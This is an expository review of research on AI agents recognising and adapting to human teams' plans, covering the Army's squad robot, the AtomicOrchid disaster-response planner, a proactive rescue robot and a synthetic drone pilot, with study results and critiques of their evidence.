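All the teammates in these studies were programs, and the monitors had a library of their plans in advance. The helicopter pilots recognised one another's plans from a library of the plans they could follow. OVERSEER assumed that the messages it overheard were truthful, and it took its library from the program that coordinated the team. The true plan was therefore always in the library. A monitor could also use the library to infer a pilot's beliefs, since a working pilot would start waiting at the way-point only if it believed it had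 arrived.

People do not choose their plans from such a list. Suppose a human attacker reaches the way-point and circles above it because the ground looks too soft to land on. The attacker is waiting, as agreed, but the only way to wait in the attacker's part of the library is to land. A program monitoring the team would detect an attacker in the air, infer that it was not following W, and raise a false alarm. Choosing the most coherent hypothesis would no longer be sound. Monitoring could also miss a real breakdown if people improvised a new plan that looked like the old one.

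The problem would be worse for diagnosis. A person might land because the other attacker did, without believing anything about the way-point, and a program that inferred beliefs from the rules in its library would wrongly attribute such a belief to that person.

Detection may be more robust. The scout, for example, guessed the wrong plan but was still right about the split. But an agent needs to know the many ways people might carry out the plan it thinks they share, and nobody can write a complete list of these for a human team.

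## A robot following an infantry squad that comes under fire

The Autonomous Squad Member was a project to design a small ground robot that would follow an infantry squad and carry its equipment. The US Army Research Laboratory led it, and researchers at the Naval Research Laboratory and the company Knexus Research worked on the robot's reasoning. *Goal Reasoning for an Autonomous Squad Member* (Gillespie, Molineaux and colleagues, 2015) described the design and demonstrated it on a simulated patrol in which the soldiers were scripted characters.

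Tambe's helicopter pilots had a duty to tell their teammates when a plan ended, but soldiers under mortar fire cannot be expected to tell a robot. Some earlier agents could change their goals during a task, but only if someone sent them the change in a fixed format. The squad robot was supposed to infer the change from the soldiers' actions and what they shouted to one another.

### From a shout to a plan

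The robot repeats a cycle of five steps, starting with converting overheard speech into facts. The designers wrote a small grammar for this, which was practical because soldiers use many standard terms. For example, the robot derives from "Enemy sniper" that somebody has a sniper rifle and is not on its team. The soldiers don't have to address the robot or phrase their words as a command.

The robot then tries to explain everything it has heard and observed, using a program called DiscoverHistory. The program keeps a running history of the patrol and revises it when a new observation doesn't fit, often by adding an event that the robot did not see. If the robot already knows of a person nearby with a sniper rifle, DiscoverHistory can identify that person as the sniper mentioned in the shout, and therefore as an enemy.

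The third step is plan recognition. A program called SET-PR compares the soldiers' inferred actions with a plan library of cases, each pairing a known plan with its goal, and returns the best match. If two soldiers are following a third along a route, the best match may be a case in which all three investigate the route. The case also predicts their next actions, such as the leader pointing and the other two moving to separate positions.

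In the last two steps, the robot chooses a goal that fits the squad's goals and makes a plan to achieve it.

### "Man down"

In the demonstration, three soldiers called member1, member2 and member3 are on a reconnaissance mission. The robot's plan model correctly shows all three as investigating a route. Member2 is setting off along the route while the others are at a checkpoint. The robot has already inferred that an unknown person fired a shot towards the checkpoint.

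Member3 then calls out "Man down". The robot interprets this as an injury to someone on its team, but nothing in its history accounts for the injury. DiscoverHistory finds two explanations:

- a bullet hit someone shortly after the shot;
- someone has been injured since the start of the patrol, and member3 is only now mentioning it.

A person would dismiss the second explanation at once, but it is consistent with the words. Neither explanation identifies the casualty.

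By this time member1 and member3 have stopped investigating the route and are responding to the sniper, so the robot's plan model is out of date. DiscoverHistory passes the more plausible explanation to SET-PR, which does not detect the change. SET-PR recognises that the two are responding to a sniper only after member3 takes up a defensive position at a tree and this action is added to the history. In the robot's log, the shout is at step 439 and the defensive position at step 462, but Gillespie and colleagues do not convert these steps into seconds, so the detection delay in seconds is unknown.

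They also do not analyse why the shout was not enough, but the design suggests a reason. SET-PR matches actions, whereas "Man down" describes an injury. The squad might respond to an injury by treating the casualty, attacking the sniper or withdrawing, and someone might shout the same words after an accident on an otherwise normal patrol. Taking up a defensive position fits far fewer plans. A current language model could interpret many more shouts than the robot could with its small grammar, but the ambiguity would remain.

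The log contains no new action by member1, yet the robot updated its estimate of member1's goal too. It probably took this goal from the matching case, since each case contains a goal for every member of the team. OVERSEER made a similar assumption when it inferred from one helicopter's message that the others were landing too. This assumption speeds up detection when a team reacts together, but the robot would have been wrong if member1 had gone to treat the casualty.

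The demonstration was one run through a scripted scenario. The robot had a fixed goal, so it could recognise that the squad had changed its plan but could not choose a new goal. Gillespie and colleagues planned to have an expert write the rules for switching goals, because a robot that switched wrongly could disrupt the mission. They left measurements of precision and recall for later, including a comparison of the robot with and without speech interpretation. It is therefore unclear how much the shout helped the robot recognise the change, and the defensive position might have been enough by itself.

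### Reconstructing what the robot did not see

*Continuous Explanation Generation in a Multi-Agent Domain* (Molineaux and Aha, 2015) explains in more detail how DiscoverHistory looks for inconsistencies. An inconsistency arises when a fact has one value after one event and a different value before a later event, with nothing in between to change it. In the paper's example, the robot expects member2 to be at the starting point, but a new observation places member2 at an unnamed location on route 1.

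DiscoverHistory first adds an event in which the robot received a position report from member2's GPS device. It then considers three possibilities for which route member2 was on when the device sent the report. The program gives each unfinished explanation a penalty score and works on the one with the lowest score first. Each assumption, such as an unseen action by a soldier, adds 10 to the score, and each added event adds 6. Smaller penalties apply for leaving the order of events uncertain, supposing that something went unnoticed for a long time, and taking each further step in the search.

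| Candidate explanation | Assumptions | Added events | Other penalties | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member2 has moved onto a route | 10 | 6 | 4 | 20 |
| Member2 was on a route from the start | 10 | 6 | 5 | 21 |
| Member2 is not on any route | 0 | 6 | 2 | 8 |

The top-ranked explanation conflicts with the observation, which specifies route 1, so the search continues and selects the explanation that member2 has walked onto route 1.

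DiscoverHistory then adds any events that would follow automatically, such as member1 and member3 seeing member2 leave. In the sniper scenario, it also records that member1 heard the shout. This is a rudimentary version of the They model that Wray and colleagues later proposed, but it covers what the soldiers have seen and heard, not what they think the plan is.

Molineaux and Aha tested the program on simulated patrols with three soldiers, who were also programs and often changed their plans. They ran each version of the test ten times and compared the inferred history with the true one, giving partial credit for incomplete matches. Recall never rose far above 0.8, partly because some events happened where the robot could not observe them. DiscoverHistory averaged 2.2 seconds per observation, and new information arrived about every 45 seconds of simulated time. A simpler program that tried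 every possible action and kept up to 30 explanations took about three minutes per observation, too long to keep up with the patrol.

These scores are for individual actions and events, so they do not measure how often the robot would notice that the soldiers had changed their plan. A history that is 80% complete could still lack the one action that reveals the change.

The robot's two programs could also reinforce each other's errors. DiscoverHistory uses the plan predicted by SET-PR to infer what the soldiers are doing, which saves time if the prediction is right. But the prediction is wrong just after the soldiers change plans. DiscoverHistory might then classify an ambiguous movement as the next step of the old plan, and SET-PR would count that step as further evidence for the old plan. Gillespie and colleagues did not test for this.

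### Matching plans with missing steps

A robot on patrol will miss some actions, misidentify others and infer some that never happened. SET-PR allows for all three errors by looking for the most similar case instead of an exact match. *Case-Based Plan Recognition Under Imperfect Observability* (Vattam and Aha, 2015) tested it on three datasets and found that it did significantly better than other methods when there were many errors, but that the other methods did as well or better when there were none.

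In *Flexible Plan-Subplan Matching for Plan Recognition in Case-Based Agents*, Frazer, Vattam and Aha (2015) measured how much of a plan such a system must observe to recognize it. They used a library of 100 plans for stacking blocks, each 20 steps long and carried out by a single agent. They introduced errors into a plan, revealed it two steps at a time, and checked whether the system retrieved the original from the library. Random guessing would succeed 1% of the time.

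SET-PR's existing matching method reached 50% accuracy only when it had seen the whole plan and no more than 10% of the steps contained errors. A new method reached 50% after the first four steps, even when half the steps contained errors. The new method was slower, but took only about an eighth of a second per match. As in the helicopter studies, the correct plan was always in the library.

*Evaluation of Goal Recognition Systems on Unreliable Data and Uninspectable Agents* (2022) later compared three approaches to recognising an agent's goal, using records of programs playing the video game Minecraft, where the goals included making bread and obtaining beef. PANDA-Rec generates possible plans and requires the observed actions to match the beginning of one exactly. Elexir-MCTS analyses actions with a grammar, rather like words in a sentence. RAGeR looks for similar stored cases by analogy,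 which makes it the closest of the three to SET-PR.

The table gives each system's F1 score after the researchers removed some of the actions at random. F1 combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1.

| System | No actions removed | 25% removed | 50% removed | 75% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PANDA-Rec | 0.73 | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| Elexir-MCTS | 0.85 | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.20 |
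| RAGeR | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.83 |

PANDA-Rec declined because it is strict. For example, if its plan for making bread alternates between harvesting wheat and picking it up, it can no longer recognise the goal after observing two harvests in a row. RAGeR even improved slightly, probably because most of the removed actions were common ones that did little to distinguish one goal from another.

RAGeR did much worse on a more complex set of disaster-relief plans. With complete records, it scored 0.41, compared with 0.92 for Elexir-MCTS and 0.88 for PANDA-Rec. With 25% of actions missing, RAGeR still scored 0.41, while the other two fell to 0.23 and 0.27. When the records contained all the actions but 25% of the details, such as the object involved, were wrong, those two scored below 0.03, which was worse than guessing.

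These tests involved identifying a single agent's goal, not detecting a switch to another goal. Tolerance for errors could make a switch harder to detect. If a robot has seen ten actions that fit a route search and then a soldier takes cover, an error-tolerant recogniser may treat the last action as a data error because the other ten still fit the old plan. Giving more weight to recent actions would reduce the delay, but a single sensor error could then make the robot abandon a correct plan model. SET-PR needed only one defensive action in the sniper scenario, but Gillespie and colleagues do not report how many cases it had to choose from or how close their scores were.

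### From one soldier to a squad

The number of possible explanations grows quickly with the size of the team. If each soldier could be pursuing any of five goals, there are 5 possibilities for one soldier, 125 for three and nearly two million for nine.

Soldiers also act at the same time. If three soldiers each carry out five steps in a fixed order, their 15 actions can occur in more than 750,000 sequences. A recogniser that stored the plan as a single sequence would miss nearly all of them. *Team Plan Recognition* (Rieffer-Champlin, 2023), a review of the field, notes that parallel actions require special methods for reasoning about time and make recognising a team's plan much more computationally demanding than recognising one person's.

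At each checkpoint in the squad's mission, the soldiers split up to search different areas and then come back together. The robot has to tell this planned split from a breakdown in coordination, and it may also have to work out who is in which group. Roles can also change while the team's goal stays the same. In an example from Gillespie and colleagues, a soldier who has been scouting takes on a goal reserved for squad leaders. A future version of the robot might infer that something had happened to the original leader, but only if it compared the soldier's current goal with earlier ones.

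Rieffer-Champlin describes two main approaches to team plan recognition. The first searches a plan library for a set of plans that together explain each observed action exactly once. Some versions allow for missing actions by accepting the best fit. The second uses a planning program, rather than a library of complete plans, to work out how the team could achieve each possible goal, then checks which of the resulting plans fit the observations. This can handle a wider range of situations, but two of the systems in the review ran out of time more often as the researchers added agents and actions.

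Of the seven methods in the review, only Argenta and Doyle's was designed to run while the team was still at work. It considers different ways of assigning agents to goals. In the squad, for example, two soldiers might be treating a casualty while a third looks for the sniper. The program finds the plans that take the least effort and fit both the assignment and the actions so far, and it treats assignments whose plans take less effort as more likely. To save time, it recalculates only some of the assignments after each new action. The other six methods analyse a record of the whole activity, so they could help explain a breakdown afterwards but could not alert a robot in time to follow the squad.

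Unreliable observations make this harder. Shvo, Sohrabi and McIlraith, in *An AI Planning-Based Approach to the Multi-Agent Plan Recognition Problem*, point out that earlier work on groups had mostly assumed perfect and complete observations of each agent's actions. Their own method may discard an observation it cannot explain, though it favours plans that leave few unexplained. Such a method might discard a soldier's unexpected dash for cover.

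The squad robot used a simpler approach. Its designers took a recogniser for single agents, labelled each action with the soldier who performed it, and stored a goal for every soldier in each case. This avoids searching all the possible assignments, but the library must contain a case resembling each combination of goals the robot might have to recognise.

### Experiments with people

The project also ran experiments to test whether people understood the robot. The researchers wanted to know how much the robot's display should reveal about its plans and reasoning, a property they called transparency. These experiments did not test whether the robot understood people.

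In *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*, Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015) asked 45 college students to play the part of a soldier monitoring the robot. The students watched an icon move along a predefined path and answered questions about what it was doing. One group saw only the robot's current status, another also saw information about its reasoning, and a third group saw predictions and uncertainty as well. The groups did not differ significantly in how well they understood the situation. Trust in the robot rose only in the group that saw its status and reasoning without predictions.

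Later results were more favourable to showing predictions. In *Agent Transparency And The Autonomous Squad Member*, participants used four versions of the display. They trusted the robot more and followed the situation best when the display showed predicted outcomes alongside the robot's plans and reasons. Selkowitz, Lakhmani and Chen (2017) also found in *Using Agent Transparency To Support Situation Awareness Of The Autonomous Squad Member* that transparency affected people's trust and awareness of the situation, but they detected no difference in workload.

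None of these experiments tested whether the robot could recognise a changed plan. In *Issues in Human‒Agent Communication*, Barnes, Lakhmani and colleagues (2019) acknowledge a related limitation of the Army's transparency research, including the work on the squad robot. Each trial was "a frozen slice of time", independent of earlier trials, whereas in real teamwork the robot and the human would have to keep up with each other as the mission changed.

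The project's third and final study included breakdowns, which the researchers staged to see how people would react. According to the Army Research Laboratory's *When it comes to robots, reliability may matter more than reasoning* (2019), participants watched simulated soldiers and a robot encounter various events on a training course. The soldiers always responded correctly, but the robot sometimes misunderstood an event and did the wrong thing. Participants who saw an error rated the robot as less reliable even if it made no further mistakes, and their ratings recovered only slowly, even when the robot explained the reasoning behind its decisions. A robot that misses a change of plan may therefore remain less trusted for some time after it has corrected its plan model. However, these participants only watched the squad and did not have to rely on the robot.

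## A planning agent and volunteers in disaster-response exercises

In AtomicOrchid, an outdoor game about disaster response, the agent makes the plan itself, whereas the squad robot had to work out a plan that the soldiers had made. The agent's model of the plan goes wrong when people don't follow the plan. In *Human-Agent Collaboration for Disaster Response*, Ramchurn, Wu and colleagues tested the agent with 24 volunteers, mostly students.

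In the game, a satellite carrying radioactive fuel had crashed, and a virtual radioactive cloud was spreading over a real area 400 metres square. Eight players had half an hour to carry 16 virtual targets to safety. Each player was a medic, firefighter, soldier or transporter, and each target needed a particular pair of roles, such as a medic and a firefighter for an injured person. The players' phones showed a map and the radiation level where they stood. Only a commander at headquarters, played by a member of the research team, could see the whole cloud.

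### How the agent paired people

With eight players and 17 tasks, the game has more than 10^400 possible states, far too many for the agent to find the best plan exactly. The agent simulates each possible pair of players carrying out each task several times. It values each assignment of a pair to a task by averaging the results, including an estimate of what could follow. It then chooses the set of assignments with the highest total value, without using any player or task twice, and plans a route for each player.

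By default, this calculation gives no weight to keeping a pair together. Suppose two pairs, each a medic and a firefighter, have just finished their tasks. If their next tasks are worth 6 points per pair when they stay together and 7 when they swap partners, the agent will swap them, for a total of 14 points instead of 12. Its simulations also assume that nobody refuses.

Each player's phone showed a partner, a target and a rough direction, with buttons to accept or reject the assignment. The agent replanned only after a completed rescue or a rejection. After a rejection, it stopped assigning that target to that player for a while and recalculated everyone's assignments.

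### Rescues with and without the agent

Ramchurn and colleagues ran one session without the agent and two with it, using different players each time. The team without the agent rescued 8 targets, while the other two rescued 12 and 11. Players' average health at the end was 40 out of 100 without the agent, and 91 and 72 with it.

In the session without the agent, the commander sent 43 task assignments by text message. The players discussed only 15 of them, and only two led to a rescue. The players made the other six rescues on their own initiative. The agent's short, uniform instructions may have been easier to follow, but one session without it is too few to separate its effect from differences between the players, and the commander was also a different person each time. Ramchurn and colleagues chose to run a few closely observed trials rather than aim for statistical significance.

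### What a rejection told the agent

Players rejected 11 of the agent's 52 instructions. All 11 would have split an existing team or paired someone with a distant player. The partners proposed in the rejected instructions were 86 metres apart on average, compared with 12 metres in the accepted ones. In nine cases, the next plan let the players stay with their current team. In the other two, players got the assignment they wanted by rejecting once more.

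Pressing a button is a quick way to reject the agent's instruction, but it doesn't give the agent a reason. In *Social Implications of Agent-based Planning Support for Human Teams*, Jiang, Fischer and colleagues analysed video of the two sessions with the agent. Two players, AW and KD, were walking to target 44 when the agent told AW to go there with a different partner and sent KD elsewhere. KD suggested that they "just decline and carry on", and both pressed reject.

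AW and KD wanted to keep their existing task. But the agent's rules treated AW as having refused target 44 and prevented the agent from assigning it to AW again for a minute. The agent sent AW two more instructions in quick succession, each with a new target and partner. "Do they know we are already on the task?" KD asked. AW eventually left to join the latest partner, and KD, who had no new task, followed.

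The agent had received an explicit signal of disagreement and misread it. A button labelled "keep my current task" would have prevented this mistake. Jiang and colleagues found that other players expected a rejection to bring them a new partner for the same target, so those players might have needed a third button. A quarter of the agent's 32 replans followed a rejection, and each of these could also interrupt other pairs, who had no idea why their orders had changed.

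### Instructions that players silently dropped

Jiang and colleagues counted 51 instructions rather than 52. They found that whether players followed an instruction depended heavily on what they were doing when it arrived.

| Situation | Instructions | Followed |
|---|---|---|
| Existing pair gets its next task | 23 | 21 (91%) |
| Players must form new pairs after a task | 10 | 5 (50%) |
| Instruction interrupts a task | 18 | 4 (22%) |

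Most of the interruptions also required new pairs, so the last row combines two reasons to refuse. In all, players did not follow 21 instructions. They rejected 11 of these and let the other 10 lapse without sending the agent any message. One team agreed to ignore the agent after it tried to interrupt their task, so it also stopped receiving rejections it could have learned from.

The figures from Ramchurn and colleagues suggest that a missing reply would not have been a reliable sign of a mismatch for the agent to use.

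| Response | Instructions | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 24 | 15 (63%) |
| No response, or no agreement between the players | 17 | 6 (35%) |
| Rejected | 11 | 0 |

Players completed 40% of the tasks across all 52 instructions. A player's silence should therefore have lowered the agent's estimate that the task would be completed only from 40% to 35%. Some silent players were already on their way to the target and hadn't bothered to press a button. Acceptance didn't guarantee completion either, partly because the agent withdrew 20 instructions when it replanned.

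Slow compliance can also look like refusal. The agent told a player, LT, to join NW, who was out of sight. LT hesitated beside her current group, apparently unsure where to go and reluctant to leave, until another player told her that NW was looking for her. By the time she reached NW two minutes later, the agent had given NW another task.

The players' positions were a better signal. If a pair walks away from its target for a minute, it has probably changed its plan, regardless of what its members have pressed. The agent used GPS positions to calculate each new plan, but it did not make a new plan when a player headed the wrong way. Until somebody finished a rescue or pressed reject, the agent could go on assuming that a pair was still carrying out a task it had dropped.

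### A commander who checks the plan

The commander could have caught such errors but had little power to correct them. Ramchurn and colleagues concluded that letting the commander step in at any time was particularly effective. Jiang and colleagues, writing about the same sessions, reported that players carried out only 5 of the commander's 16 instructions about tasks and teams. These findings are hard to reconcile. The group redesigned the system to give headquarters more control.

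*In-the-loop or on-the-loop?*, by Fischer, Greenhalgh and colleagues, reports two further sessions that tested the new version. Two people at headquarters could now edit the agent's assignments before players saw them and mark existing ones to keep. In one case, players CE and KH were heading for target 03, but at least one of them had not pressed accept, so the agent treated both as available and proposed a different target. One of the people at headquarters saw on the map where the pair were going, realised what had happened, and told the agent to keep the assignment. The correction took 24 seconds, and the pair never knew about it.

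Headquarters approved 39 assignments, of which players accepted 30, rejected one and left eight unanswered. Players completed 72% of the approved assignments, compared with about 41% of those sent in the earlier version. The increases in acceptance and completion were statistically significant, but the test treated 90 assignments as independent when they came from only four groups of players. Fischer and colleagues also caution that they improved the phone display between versions. The share of targets rescued hardly changed, from 72% to 70%. Checking the plan seems to have spared players many unwelcome instructions, but it did not clearly help them rescue more targets.

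People at headquarters made mistakes too. One person replaced three of the agent's four opening assignments with targets close to the cloud. Two players "died", and the team completed only one of the three new assignments. At other times, people at headquarters approved plans so quickly that they let through needless changes of partner.

### Planning for refusal

Fischer and colleagues suggested that the agent could account for how likely players were to respond. Wu, Ramchurn and colleagues, in *Agile Planning for Real-World Disaster Response*, had already built a planner that did something similar for rejections. For any plan, it estimates how likely each possible combination of players is to reject it. The planner first assumes that everyone will obey. It then discounts each plan by the chance of a rejection and works out what to offer next if players reject it.

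The compliance rates above can change which option is better. In the earlier example, swapping partners was worth 14 points and staying together 12. If players follow 50% of instructions to form new pairs and 91% of instructions to stay together, and an ignored instruction is worth nothing, swapping has an expected value of 7 points and staying together about 11, so the agent should keep the pairs together.

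Wu and colleagues trained the planner on the earlier trials and compared it with ordinary replanning in two pilot runs, each with eight new players. With the new planner, players rejected no plans and completed 80% of the tasks in 17 minutes, compared with eight rejected plans and 75% of the tasks in 19 minutes under ordinary replanning. Wu and colleagues say that these runs are not statistically conclusive. The new planner also scored higher and needed less computing time in computer simulations, where they could repeat the test 1,000 times, but the simulated responders' preferences were random.

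This method reduces the number of breakdowns but does not detect those that still occur. It learns from accepted and rejected plans, so it learns little from a player who ignores the phone. Even in a run with no rejections, some players could have done something else without rejecting the plan.

Professional rescuers might behave differently from volunteers. Ramchurn and colleagues note that soldiers and firefighters train to obey orders, while medics and transport providers do not always do so. ORCHID, the research project behind AtomicOrchid, also had emergency responders evaluate HAC-ER, a larger prototype that helps coordinate drones and people on the ground. HAC-ER tracks where shared information came from, which could help trace an outdated instruction to its source once somebody notices it is outdated.

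### A robot that helps without being asked

An agent that infers what people are doing can help them without waiting for them to press a button, but it may infer wrongly. Zhang, Narayanan and colleagues (2015), in *A Human Factors Analysis of Proactive Support in Human-robot Teaming*, studied this kind of help in a simulated office building after a disaster. Each of 16 volunteers remotely controlled one robot while a second, autonomous robot called Mary worked alongside it. Together they had to find two casualties, one critically injured, and bring each to a treatment room along with a medical kit. The volunteer then treated the casualty by solving puzzles.

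Mary always chose its own goal to fit the volunteer's. In one version, it could identify the volunteer's goal only if the volunteer reported it. In the other, it could also infer the goal from two security cameras that covered parts of the building.

For each possible goal, Mary compares the shortest plan that includes the observed action with the shortest plan that avoids it. If avoiding the action would take D more steps, Mary scores the goal as 1/(1 + e^(−βD)), where β sets how strongly the difference in steps affects the score. Suppose β is 1 and the volunteer's robot turns down a corridor. If the volunteer is going to the treatment room, avoiding that corridor would add two steps, so D is 2 and the score is 0.88. If the volunteer is still searching, taking the corridor adds two steps, so D is −2 and the score is 0.12. If these were the only possible goals and were equally likely beforehand,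 Mary would be 88% confident that the volunteer is going to the treatment room.

When one goal is probable enough, Mary assumes the volunteer is pursuing it, removes that goal from its own list, and may switch to something more useful. For example, if Mary infers that the volunteer is bringing in the critical casualty, it can stop searching and fetch a medical kit.

Teams with the proactive version finished the whole task significantly faster but did not treat the critical casualty significantly faster. Volunteers rated the proactive robot as a better teammate and reported their own goals to it significantly less often. They also rated their mental workload as higher with it, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.404).

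Zhang and colleagues treat the workload ratings as support for their hypothesis that proactive help increases workload, but the evidence is too weak to support it. The volunteers with the proactive robot also did better on the puzzles, which might mean they had more attention to spare. The puzzle result is also weak. The paper reports p < 0.01, but its test statistic, F(1,14) = 4.64, corresponds to a p-value just under 0.05.

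Zhang and colleagues describe how Mary could make a wrong inference. A volunteer might drive to the treatment room empty-handed, or deliver medical kits before finding anyone. Mary could then infer that the volunteer had found the critical casualty and stop looking, so nobody would be searching for the person who most needed help. The researchers do not report how often Mary was wrong, so the experiment does not show how much harm such errors do.

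Acting on an inference is worthwhile when its probability p times the benefit B of being right exceeds (1 − p) times the loss C from being wrong, which means p must be greater than C/(B + C). If fetching the kit early saves one minute but abandoning the search by mistake loses three, Mary should be more than 75% sure before it acts. If a mistake loses nine minutes, the threshold rises to 90%.

Mary could limit the harm from its mistakes by making them easy to correct. It told the volunteer whenever it changed its goal, and the volunteer could order it to stop. But volunteers reported their goals less often when Mary could infer them, so Mary had fewer reports to check its inferences against.

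## A drone crew with an artificial pilot

In experiments at Arizona State University, an artificial pilot flew a simulated reconnaissance drone with two people. The agents in the disaster exercises could follow their teammates by GPS or security camera, but this pilot's only information about its teammates' plans came from the messages they typed to it. The US Air Force Research Laboratory built the pilot to work as a full member of the crew, and the researchers called it a "synthetic teammate".

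*Synthetic Teammates as Team Players* (Cooke, Demir and McNeese, 2016) describes the main test of the working pilot. *Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate* (McNeese, Demir and colleagues, 2018) is the later journal article on the comparison. In other experiments, a hidden experimenter played the pilot and made it fail on purpose.

### Three roles and the order of messages

The crew has to photograph targets while keeping to a safe route. The navigator plans the route and knows the limits on speed and altitude at each waypoint. The pilot controls the drone's heading, speed and altitude. The photographer sets the camera and takes the pictures.

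For each target, information has to pass between them in a fixed order:

1. the navigator tells the pilot about the next waypoint;
2. the pilot and the photographer agree on a speed and altitude that suit the camera;
3. the photographer tells the other two whether the photo is good.

A mission lasts up to 40 minutes and usually has 11 or 12 targets. The order of messages stays the same throughout, so the pilot's plan model mainly has to track which waypoint comes next and which limits apply there.

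This can go wrong even when everyone sends correct information. In an example from Cooke and colleagues' instructions to participants, the navigator announces that the next waypoint is an exit called SEL. The photographer, still busy with the current target, then asks the pilot to climb above 3,000 feet. The pilot may take this as a limit for SEL. When the navigator adds that there are no restrictions, meaning at SEL, the two messages seem to contradict each other.

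To prevent such mix-ups, the researchers told the navigator to put everything about a waypoint into one message. They also gave both people templates to follow, because the pilot could not handle the full range of ordinary wording. The pilot was built on ACT-R, a software model of human cognition, and had about 2,400 rules and a vocabulary of 58,000 words. It could cope with some misspellings but would probably not recognise "haere" as the waypoint H-area.

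### Artificial, novice and expert pilots

In the main experiment, 30 crews each flew five missions. Ten crews had the artificial pilot, ten had a novice human pilot, and ten had an experimenter acting as an expert pilot. The experimenter followed a script for requesting and passing on information at the right moments. All the navigators and photographers were human participants, mostly students.

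| Average | Artificial pilot | Novice pilot | Expert pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crew's mission score | 293 | 249 | 398 |
| Target-processing score | 820 | 866 | 939 |
| Pilot's own score | 608 | 765 | 854 |
| Status updates | 14.9 | 19.3 | 25.5 |
| Questions about others' status, first mission | 5.5 | 14.2 | 17.9 |
| Questions about others' status, last mission | 5.8 | 7.4 | 12.7 |
| Repeated requests | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.41 |

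All three scores start at 1,000 and lose points for errors and delays. The expert's crews had the best mission scores. The crews with the artificial pilot did not differ significantly from those with a novice, though ten crews of each kind may be too few to detect a real difference.

The artificial pilot's crews were significantly worse at processing targets. A crew loses one point for every second the drone spends within range of a target and 200 points for a bad or missed photo. The 46-point gap between these crews and the novices' crews therefore equals 46 extra seconds at every target, or one more failed photo for every four or five targets.

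These averages leave out the pilot's worst failures. In four of its 50 missions, the artificial pilot stopped interacting with its teammates, even when they sent clear and timely messages. Cooke and colleagues filled in the missing scores with statistical estimates.

The researchers call volunteering information "pushing" and asking for it "pulling". Crews with human pilots asked fewer questions as they gained experience, and those with novice pilots asked roughly half as many by the end. Crews with the artificial pilot asked about as many at the end as at the beginning.

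Cooke and colleagues conclude that the crews with the artificial pilot asked for information more than they volunteered it. Their counts only partly support this. These crews sent more than twice as many status updates as questions and asked fewer questions than the other crews, but they also volunteered the least information and repeated their requests the most, and practice did not reduce their need to ask.

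### Why a competent pilot can disturb the plan

Before the artificial pilot worked with people, it scored 889 in 120 test runs with simple programs as its teammates, well above the average human pilot. With human teammates, its score fell to 608 and varied far more than human pilots' scores.

The change of teammates probably explains much of this drop, although Cooke and colleagues did not separate its effect from that of technical faults. The pilot needed an accurate plan to fly well. A simple program can supply each waypoint on time and in the expected words, but people send information late, split it across messages or phrase it differently.

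The artificial pilot also did little to keep its teammates up to date on the plan. According to *The Evolution of Human-Autonomy Teams in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems Operations* (2019), which reviews three of the experiments, the pilot could identify the information it needed but not what its teammates needed or when.

Suppose the navigator adds a new target and tells only the pilot. A human pilot might mention it to the photographer, who could then have the camera ready on arrival. If the artificial pilot flies there without telling the photographer, the photographer discovers the change only when the drone arrives. The drone then has to wait while the photographer adjusts the camera and negotiates a different altitude. The pilot has followed its instructions, but the photographer has been working from an old plan.

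Asking for information takes longer than receiving it unprompted, because a teammate must first open the question. In an earlier experiment with human crews, recipients opened text messages an average of 10.5 seconds after they were sent. One avoidable question per target would therefore add about two minutes of waiting to a mission with 12 targets.

Lematta (2019) points out in *Exploratory Team Cognition and Resilience in Human Agent Teaming* that the pilot also did not confirm that it had understood a message. The navigator might have given the pilot the right waypoint but had no sign that it had updated its plan model, so the waypoint was not yet what Clark calls common ground.

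The artificial pilot's lack of anticipation seems to have led its teammates to anticipate less too. *The Evolution of Human-Autonomy Teams* calls such influence "entrainment" and considers it one of the most significant findings of the research. Because of entrainment, an agent that volunteers little could receive less information for its own plan model. The expert pilot seems to have had the opposite effect, since that pilot's crews volunteered the most. The artificial pilot's behaviour may not be the only reason its teammates anticipated less, because the templates may also have discouraged them from adding useful remarks.

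### Disruptions as a test of awareness

A crew can complete a routine mission without showing whether its members would notice a change of plan. The researchers therefore introduced disruptions they called roadblocks. In different experiments, they added a target during the mission, disguised a target as a hazard, or cut communication between two members.

They based their approach on a measure called Coordinated Awareness of Situation by Teams (CAST). Unlike the usual tests of shared mental models, CAST assesses what the team does when something unexpected happens. *Team Coordination of Team Situation Awareness in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2019) describes it as a measure of both effectiveness and efficiency. Members have to notice the change in time, and those whose help is needed have to act on it. Because efficiency counts, telling everybody everything would not be an ideal response.

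The chat system recorded who sent each message, who received it, and when it was sent and opened. Researchers could use this record to work out who first mentioned a problem, whom they told and how long the crew took to respond. The record could not show that someone had noticed a problem but kept quiet about it.

Some disruptions were poor tests. In an experiment with 20 all-human crews, most people did not notice when the experimenters cut communication between two members. Text replies were often slow anyway, so a missing reply was a weak sign of a mismatch.

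In comparing the three kinds of pilot, Cooke and colleagues scored each disruption as overcome or not. The odds of overcoming a disruption were about four times as high for the expert's crews as for the novices', and about seven times as high as for the artificial pilot's. For example, if the expert's crews overcame 80% of disruptions, these ratios would imply about 49% for the novices' crews and 37% for the artificial pilot's. The difference between the novices' crews and the artificial pilot's was not statistically significant.

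The number of disruptions also varied between crews, because the drone's position triggered them. The expert's crews triggered the most. The success rates being compared therefore come from somewhat different sets of problems.

Another measure, "determinism", captured repetition in the crews' messages. The researchers recorded which members sent a message in each minute, then looked for pairs of minutes in which the same members had written. Determinism is the share of these matches that belong to a longer repeated sequence. Suppose the navigator, pilot and photographer each write in turn, one per minute, and then do so again in the same order. All three matches form one repeated sequence, so determinism is 100%. If the pilot and photographer swap places the second time, there are still three matches, but none belongs to a longer repeated sequence, so determinism is 0%.

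Communication was most rigid in the artificial pilot's crews, least stable in the novices' crews, and in between in the expert's crews. *The Evolution of Human-Autonomy Teams* argues that this moderate stability helped the expert's crews adapt. But the expert was also a better pilot, so the moderate stability may have been a result of good teamwork rather than its cause. In one of the artificial pilot's crews, high determinism was partly due to periods when nobody was writing.

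*Team situation awareness in human-autonomy teaming* examined the drone and its controls as well as the messages. When conditions changed, the expert's crews reorganised their activity in all three respects. The artificial pilot's crews reorganised less and overcame fewer disruptions than the expert's.

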